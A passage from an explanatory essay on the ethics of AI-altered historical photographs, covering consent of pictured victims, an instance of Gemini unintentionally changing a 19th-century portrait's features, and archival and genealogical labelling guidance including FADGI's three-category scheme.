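A label doesn't address the other complaint, that the people pictured never consented. The prisoners didn't choose to sit for the camera, and they can't object to what an artist does with their faces. Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because the dead can't give it and artists would have to abandon most historical subjects. It matters more when taking the original picture was part of the abuse, as with the S-21 portraits and the daguerreotypes of Renty and Delia. In those cases an artist has good reason to ask survivors or descendants first,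 even if no law requires it.

Altered pictures can also help the public remember the past. The Archival Producers Alliance, which represents researchers who find old footage for films, accepts that AI-generated images can tell the stories of people missing from the historical record. PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance develops guidelines for AI use in documentaries* also reports the group's warning that an image presented as real in one film may reappear in others as fact. Loughrey would have had a stronger defence if he had presented the smiles as fiction, though many survivors would still have found them cruel.

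Falsification can also be accidental. The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* shows a portrait from about 1885 that a genealogist edited with Google's Gemini in September 2025. The genealogist asked Gemini to convert the portrait to black and white, improve the contrast and remove spots, but it also changed the woman's mouth, nose and neckline and left out her brooch. The new version could easily mislead a relative trying to identify her.

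### What archives and genealogists recommend

Archives have begun to write rules for such pictures. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from a group of American federal agencies that includes the Library of Congress, offers three categories, which an artist could apply to "Migrant Mother" like this:

| Category | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Improves the picture without substantially altering its content | A scan with less noise and corrected exposure |
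| AI-modified | Changes the content, but the result still derives mainly from the source | The same family in a motel room |
| AI-generated | Creates most of the content from instructions or other inputs | A new migrant family from a typed prompt |

Colourising probably counts as modification, because the program has to invent the colours. The draft recommends recording which AI system made the change, what it did and whether a person reviewed the result. It also warns that social media sites and screenshots often strip these records from a file, so an artist who posts a picture online needs a visible label.

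In its *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026), the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy asks people who alter pictures of the dead to visibly label every altered image, cite the original, and never use the altered version to prove someone's identity or when and where they lived.

Other guidance is mainly for archives. In April 2026 archivists and film researchers released a toolkit with templates for licensing new material and questions for checking whether it is authentic, according to Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* asks archives to record which items are closed and why, so that AI systems can follow those restrictions.

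None of this guidance binds an artist unless an archive makes it a condition of access. In example A, a caption such as "AI-modified from Dorothea Lange's 'Migrant Mother', 1936, Library of Congress" would meet the genealogists' first two requests. It would also let viewers find the photograph and see what the artist changed.
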